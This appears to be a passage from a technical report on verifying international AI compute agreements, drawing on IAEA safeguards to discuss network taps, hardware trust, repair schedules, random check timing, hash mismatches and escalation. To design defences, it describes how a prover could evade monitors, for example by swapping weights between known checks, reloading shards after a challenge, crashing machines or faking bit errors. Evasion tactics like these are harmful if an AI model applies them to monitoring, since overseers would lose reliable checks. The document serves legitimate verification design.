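If the prover controlled every answer and ran the cluster at full capacity, it could send out a 1 TB model in under three days and the 560 MB adapter in under two minutes. Exact replay is worth the trouble because it prevents the prover from choosing the words in its answers.

Incoming data is harder to control. Users can write anything in their questions, so the prover could hide instructions or training data there, and the gateway would hash them like any other input. If everything needed for training is already inside the perimeter, the traffic may show no sign of training until the results leave.

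Replay also tests only the work that the prover has reported, so the verifier still has to account for the rest of the accelerators' time. The rounding errors can help with this because they often vary with batch size, so a replay can reveal that a chip was processing more requests than the prover reported. In Cankaya's tests, however, batch size stopped affecting how a model processed its input once the input was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software also gives the same results for every batch size, so an agreement might have to forbid it.

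### Who trusts the monitor

The verifier has to know that the monitor's data are genuine, and the host has to know that the monitor isn't being used to spy on it. The IAEA has long experience with the verifier's problem because it sometimes shares instruments with the operators it inspects.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the conditions for sharing equipment. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement. Besides the assessment that every instrument goes through, experts must look for weaknesses in the system as the two parties will use it. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator may not touch it unless the IAEA is present. Only the IAEA may install software updates. The IAEA assumes that a hostile state knows everything about the system except its passwords and keys, and can practise on a copy.

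Operators find this frustrating and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. If someone then asked whether anyone had tampered with either, the IAEA could only say that it did not know.

The IAEA also prefers not to share data, and its partners may never see some of what the instruments record. An AI company would be unlikely to accept this from a device attached to cables that carry its customers' conversations. In Cankaya's design, the prover therefore sees every bit the tap sends out, recomputes the hashes, and confirms that the output contains nothing else. This reveals little to the prover, who already knows the traffic.

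A tap designed to leak information might still vary the timing or colour of its light to send a hidden message. To prevent this, the prover's relay converts the signal to electricity and back into light before it leaves the building. Because the verifier can't simply trust the relay, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device.

Tolk and Zendel also warn that sharing data lets the operator learn when the equipment has failed and perhaps take advantage. A prover watching the hashes would notice if they stopped, but so would the verifier, who would at least know exactly when the gap began.

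The isolated room is more sensitive than the taps because the verifier's computers there handle the actual weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, built by the prover, the verifier and a third party, whose results must match before any verdict leaves the room. The room might hold only three racks, so the prover could guard it far more strictly than the whole data centre.

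### Trusted chips or simple parts

Researchers disagree about whether rival states could ever share a computer chip that both of them trust.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think sealing and watching an AI cluster is feasible. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose putting a small "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure with each accelerator or group of accelerators. It could examine everything that goes in and out of the accelerators, and some of their internal state, and then sign a statement such as "this model used less than a certain amount of training". In effect, it would replace the neutral inspector that rival states cannot agree on. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking an accelerator that had missed a required update.

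The processor's design would be public to reassure all sides. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips to compare them with the design. They also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner sets after manufacture, so that a saboteur at the factory cannot easily know what to attack. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks, with the majority result accepted.

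In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya recommends giving up on mutually trusted processors for this purpose. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing the chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, so scanning random chips might miss them. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

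Under Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own processors, and both sides inspect the parts that connect them. The most important part is the optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together and contains no logic that someone could secretly program. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The simple parts could also be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer built the monitor into its accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. If work started now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding a monitor to existing servers would be faster, and they suggest doing so by replacing the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers. Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can install within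 weeks or months.

Unlike a tap at the edge of the cluster, a monitor beside the accelerator might read the HBM directly and check the declared weights and the rest of the memory while the model runs. This is a considerable advantage for the narrow question of whether weights have changed. Baker and colleagues similarly judge that features built into chips offer the most insight but have severe security problems, while separate devices are easier to add and to secure.

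The two camps partly agree. Having three processors vote is a form of cross-checking, and Cankaya also regards enclosures and seals as useful extra layers. For an agreement in the next few years, the simple parts seem the better choice because they don't require either side to prove that a complicated chip contains no sabotage. But they do require a large, well-guarded perimeter that people must keep crossing to make repairs.

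### Repairs

Accelerators fail often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* takes its failure rate from Meta, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s:

16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 50,700 accelerator-hours per failure

The figures date from 2024 and come from training, and the researchers found no equivalent for inference. Rounded to 50,000 hours, the rate implies 48 failures a day in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If every failure meant opening an enclosure, its size would make a large difference:

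| What one enclosure contains | Average time between openings | Accelerators exposed per day in a cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 5.7 years | 48 |
| A server with 8 | 260 days | 384 |
| A rack with 72 | 29 days | 3,456 |
| The whole building | 30 minutes | 100,000 |

Operators do not intend to open a cask of spent fuel, so a broken seal on one is cause for alarm. They do open the core of a power reactor, but if it refuels every 18 months, they do so on a schedule that inspectors know. Operators would open a sealed AI rack about 19 times as often as that core, at unpredictable times, and a broken seal would usually mean that someone had replaced a part.

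Many failures need only a restart. If one in five needs a technician, a rack has to be opened about every five months. An operator could delay opening it by building in spare accelerators. Assuming that failures are independent and spares last until needed, a rack of 72 would need 7 spares (roughly 10 percent more accelerators) for a 99 percent chance of staying shut for a year, and about 22 (roughly 30 percent more) for five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept 5 percent extra cost to satisfy a regulation, and perhaps 20 percent with strong political support. They note that spares work better in racks where every accelerator connects to central switches than in grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

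Alternatively, inspectors could attend the repairs, as they do for the IAEA's shared instruments. If each of the 48 daily failures needed a one-hour visit from an inspector, one cluster of 100,000 accelerators would occupy about ten full-time staff, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors worldwide. Saving repairs for a weekly visit would make the work easier to plan and leave at most about 0.3 percent of the cluster's accelerators out of use.

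Restoring confidence in a rack's memory after a repair takes little time by nuclear standards. If technicians open a rack without disks every 29 days and each wipe takes 43 minutes, wiping takes about nine hours a year. But a wipe wouldn't reveal a radio transmitter a technician had hidden behind the power supply, so someone also has to inspect the new parts and the wiring.

Unlike HBM, a solid-state drive removed from the cluster keeps its contents without power, so a technician could carry a 1 TB model out of the building in a pocket without sending anything through the taps. Faulty drives would therefore have to stay on site until the inspectors had seen them destroyed.

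## How often to check, and what a failed check means

The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material by estimating how much of it a state would need for a bomb and how long the state would take to make the parts. A verifier of AI hardware needs similar estimates for training, and a plan for failed checks.

### How the IAEA sets its pace

The relevant amount is the significant quantity, the IAEA's term for roughly how much nuclear material is needed to make one weapon. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and these figures allow for losses in processing. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

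The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. In the 2001 edition of its Glossary, the IAEA wrote that it should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, and set these goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
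|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspection intervals only loosely match the time needed to convert nuclear material into weapon parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have weapon parts about three weeks before the next inspection. The 2022 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary keeps the conversion times but gives no detection goals in months.

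The significant quantity also affects how many items inspectors check. The IAEA uses the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D the number of items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so that D = 4. For the agency's usual detection levels of 20, 50 and 90 percent, inspectors must check 6, 16 and 44 containers.

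Some critics think the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. A single container would then hold more than one significant quantity, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 containers for a 90 percent chance of detection.

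### How much change to a model matters

The number of bytes that change is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, by rewarding correct answers. Its score on a set of maths word problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. The size of the gain depends partly on the test set-up. In a different one, the same model's score on those problems rose only from 88 to 92 percent, though its average over six maths tests rose from 40 to 50 percent.

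The 13 numbers control a change spread across the model's weights, so a hash of the weights would reveal the change if the operator merged it in. But anyone who has the original model and knows the method's fixed settings can recreate the change from the 13 numbers alone, which take up only 26 bytes. At one kilobit per second, the limit on leaks that Cankaya considers realistic, someone could send them out of the building in about a fifth of a second.

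The training was also small. It made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem on each pass, for a total of 90,000 answers. If an answer averages 300 tokens and each token takes about 8 operations per weight, the training took about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over an hour on one H100.

That is far below the 10^23 FLOP of further training that the MIRI draft would allow. Under such an agreement, the natural equivalent of a significant quantity is an amount of computation. The conversion time is then the time the declared hardware would take to perform it:

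T = C / (n × r)

where C is the computation, n the number of accelerators and r the useful speed of each. The table uses 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as before, and the three thresholds in the MIRI draft.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training) | 10^24 FLOP (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days |
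| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours |

Real runs would take longer, because large clusters lose time to startup and communication, but a verifier would still have hours or days where the IAEA has weeks or months. The relevant number of accelerators may also exceed one site's total, since Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could split a large run across several small, innocuous-looking data centres.

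Scher and colleagues use a broader measure, "breakout time", which is the time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence to when it succeeds. Destroying chips would lengthen it, unless algorithms improved in the meantime. A cheaper way to gain time is to connect accelerators with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference. Scher and Thiergart find this promising and relatively hard to cheat, but see many drawbacks, including its dependence on current training methods.

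### Timing the checks

Suppose checks arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and the prover cannot predict them. A substitution that lasts t hours escapes with probability

P = e^(−λt)

With an average of one check an hour, a one-hour substitution goes undetected 37 percent of the time and a ten-minute one 85 percent. The probability that ten separate one-hour substitutions all go undetected is about 0.005 percent. It is the same for sixty ten-minute substitutions, because it depends only on the total time, so the prover gains nothing by splitting the training into short sessions.

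Random checks sometimes leave a long gap. If the verifier sets a maximum gap, any substitution that lasts longer will overlap a check. But a prover who knows that checks come exactly on the hour can swap the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next. The verifier can avoid both problems by checking at random times and adding a check whenever three hours have passed without one.

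| Schedule | Ten minutes | Just under an hour | Just over three hours | Ten sessions of just under an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, known to the prover | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Random, one an hour on average | 85% | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Random, with a three-hour maximum | 85% | 37% | 0 | 0.005% |

*Chance that a substitution escapes every check*

These figures assume that a check catches any substitution in progress, which is true only if the prover must answer before it could restore the original weights. Reloading a 50 GB shard may take only five seconds, so a prover with a minute to answer could reload the shard after each challenge and pass every check, however frequent.

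Hashing the whole shard would take about 90 seconds at the speed of Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, which is too slow for such a deadline. The challenge therefore has to cover random parts of memory, as in the residency test. The prover needs to fetch only those parts, so the deadline has to be even shorter.

For a 90 percent chance of catching a run that takes time T, the average gap between checks can be at most T / ln 10, or about 0.43T. A run of 10^22 FLOP on 10,000 accelerators would therefore require a check every 18 minutes on average.

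Checking accelerators at different times could make this much easier. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 6,900 accelerator-hours, whether the prover uses 1,000 accelerators for seven hours or 10,000 for 42 minutes. If the verifier challenges each accelerator independently and at random, an average of λ times an hour, the run goes undetected with probability e^(−6,900λ). An average of one check per accelerator every four months would then give a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

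However, staggered checks work only if each accelerator holds different data or cannot pass the challenge on to one that holds the same shard. Otherwise the verifier has to challenge all of them at once and accept the shorter gaps. Neither method detects training in spare memory.

Accelerators could also check themselves and store the results. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes this for small unattended devices and separates two intervals. The time between measurements determines how long an intruder can stay unnoticed, and the time between collections affects how long the verifier takes to find out. An accelerator might measure its memory every ten minutes and report once a day. It would need a log the prover could not alter, but Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the counters on current GPUs.

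Baker and colleagues estimate that making verification several times faster typically costs several times as much. They see little value in saving a few hours if political deliberations then take days. Other governments would not have time to interrupt a 42-minute run under any schedule. They would learn of it afterwards, so the checks would have to work mainly by deterring the prover.

### When a check fails

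The IAEA treats a warning from a seal or camera as a reason to verify the material, not as proof that any is missing. It uses the term "anomaly" both for unusual conditions that might result from diversion and for anything that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion, such as a refusal of access. If someone breaks a seal by accident, the agency expects to hear about it by the fastest means available.

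A hash mismatch means that something really is different, but the cause may still be innocent:

- A memory error has flipped a bit.
- The operator has updated the model without registering the new version.
- New software stores the same weights in a different numerical format.
- A technician has replaced an accelerator and not finished loading it.

At the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day. If one in a hundred of those failures caused a mismatch, the verifier would see about 175 mismatches a year from failures alone. Suppose the verifier also sees a one in ten chance that the prover will cheat that year, and that cheating would cause two mismatches. Cheating would account for about 0.1 percent of the expected mismatches (0.2 out of 175.2), so a single mismatch would be very weak evidence of cheating.

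Timed checks add another kind of false alarm, which occurs when an honest prover answers late. The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of about 1 percent in its material accounting. With hourly checks on each of 100,000 accelerators, that rate would produce almost nine million false alarms a year. To have only one a year, the verifier would need a rate of about one in a billion. Repeating a late challenge would not help much, because by then a cheating prover would have had time to restore the weights.

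### Why a second hash does not settle the matter

If a seal is broken, inspectors can remeasure the uranium to find out whether any is missing. Hashing the weights again after a failed check doesn't explain the failure. If the second hash matches, the operator may have reloaded the weights after a memory error, or may have restored them after training something else. If it doesn't match, the verifier still doesn't know why the weights changed.

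The mismatching data is the most useful evidence, but operators often restart a faulty machine, which can erase that data. An agreement could require the prover to disconnect the accelerator from the network, leave it powered on, and commit to a hash of everything in its memory. Computers in a secure room at the data centre could then compare the memory contents with the registered weights.

| Explanation | What the comparison should show | What the records should show |
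|---|---|---|
| Memory error | One or a few wrong bits | An error report from that accelerator |
| Model update | A complete match with another version | A hash registered before the update |
| Different format | A match after the stated conversion | The software version and conversion settings |
| Repair | Missing or incomplete weights | A fault report, serial numbers and camera footage |
| Training | Changes to many weights, or unrelated data | Unexplained traffic or accelerator time |

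A prover could fake some of this evidence, for example by restoring the weights and then flipping one bit. It could also crash the machine to avoid answering, so a missing answer has to count as a failed check. Records the prover had committed to before the challenge, such as the hashes from network taps, would be harder to fake.

The number of simultaneous mismatches also helps identify the cause. Memory errors usually affect one accelerator at a time. If a prover replaces the weights on 1,000 accelerators and the verifier challenges them all while the replacements are loaded, it will find 1,000 mismatches at once. A software update could have the same effect, which is a good reason to require operators to register updates in advance.

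### Deterring a party that wants to stay hidden

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties that are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. They argue that this describes many businesses and governments, and that protecting against such parties can be much more efficient than making cheating impossible. Their protocols detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor. In one protocol, a party has to send a scrambled program that it could have tampered with. It prepares two copies, and the recipient opens one at random to check it, which gives a deterrence factor of 1/2. With ten copies, of which the recipient opens nine, the factor rises to 9/10.

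Whether this is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a prover gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating does not pay if

dL > (1 − d)G, or equivalently d > G / (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain, any chance of detection above 20 percent is enough to deter cheating. Governments can't measure the gain and loss this precisely, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable.

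The main objection is that the prover can blame a malfunction. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols accuse only parties that cheated, and a hash mismatch doesn't meet that condition because a malfunction can also cause one. Suppose the verifier notices 90 percent of substitutions but can prove cheating in only one in ten of those cases. If the prover goes unpunished in the rest, the effective detection probability d is 9 percent, and the prover's loss when punished has to be about ten times its gain from cheating. Punishing every mismatch would not solve this, because it would also punish honest provers and give them less reason to comply.

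*Calling Out Cheaters* extends the cryptographic model so that whoever detects cheating also receives a certificate that can convince others, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that fear of public exposure would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. A signed wrong hash would convince other governments that the device had given a wrong answer, but they could still disagree about why.

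Baker argues that weak verification may also give honest states a reason to break an agreement first, in case others are already breaking it.

The parties could agree in advance on how many unexplained mismatches to tolerate. If a cluster normally has 175 a year and they occur independently, a limit of about 206 would give the verifier roughly a 1 percent chance of accusing an honest prover. A cheat could then hide about 30 mismatches among the ordinary ones, much as a plant operator can hide a small theft within measurement error. More reliable hardware and better fault records would allow a lower limit.

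### How far to escalate

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings:

1. **Ask for clarification**, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in some arms control agreements.
2. **Investigate more closely**, for example by sampling more of the suspect accelerators.
3. **Allow more intrusive checks**, with more detailed results or people reading material that only programs normally see.
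4. **Pause some or all of the prover's clusters** during the investigation.
5. **Apply part of a penalty**, or threaten one, so that a party cannot get away with a series of ambiguous violations.

The IAEA's process also begins with consultation. If the state's explanations and routine inspections are not enough, the agency can request a special inspection, which may involve extra visits or access to other places and information. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about what inspectors learn, because even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. They would therefore have the prover's own employees examine the suspect material first, and the verifier would read the code only if that failed.

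The parties also have to escalate a failed check faster than the IAEA does. The agency usually reports the results of an inspection to the state within 60 days, and a dispute over access can last much longer, as the one with Iran has. In 60 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the MIRI draft's limit for a new training run. The parties may therefore want to pause the suspect hardware before they finish discussing the cause.

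Baker and colleagues treat a pause as an emergency measure because of its economic cost, but a pause need not cover a whole data centre. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a price they use in another calculation, pausing a rack of 72 accelerators for two weeks costs about $48,000, while pausing 10,000 accelerators costs $6.7 million. They describe a pause as turning the clusters off, which would also erase the HBM. The prover should therefore disconnect the suspect machines and preserve the contents of their memory before powering them down.
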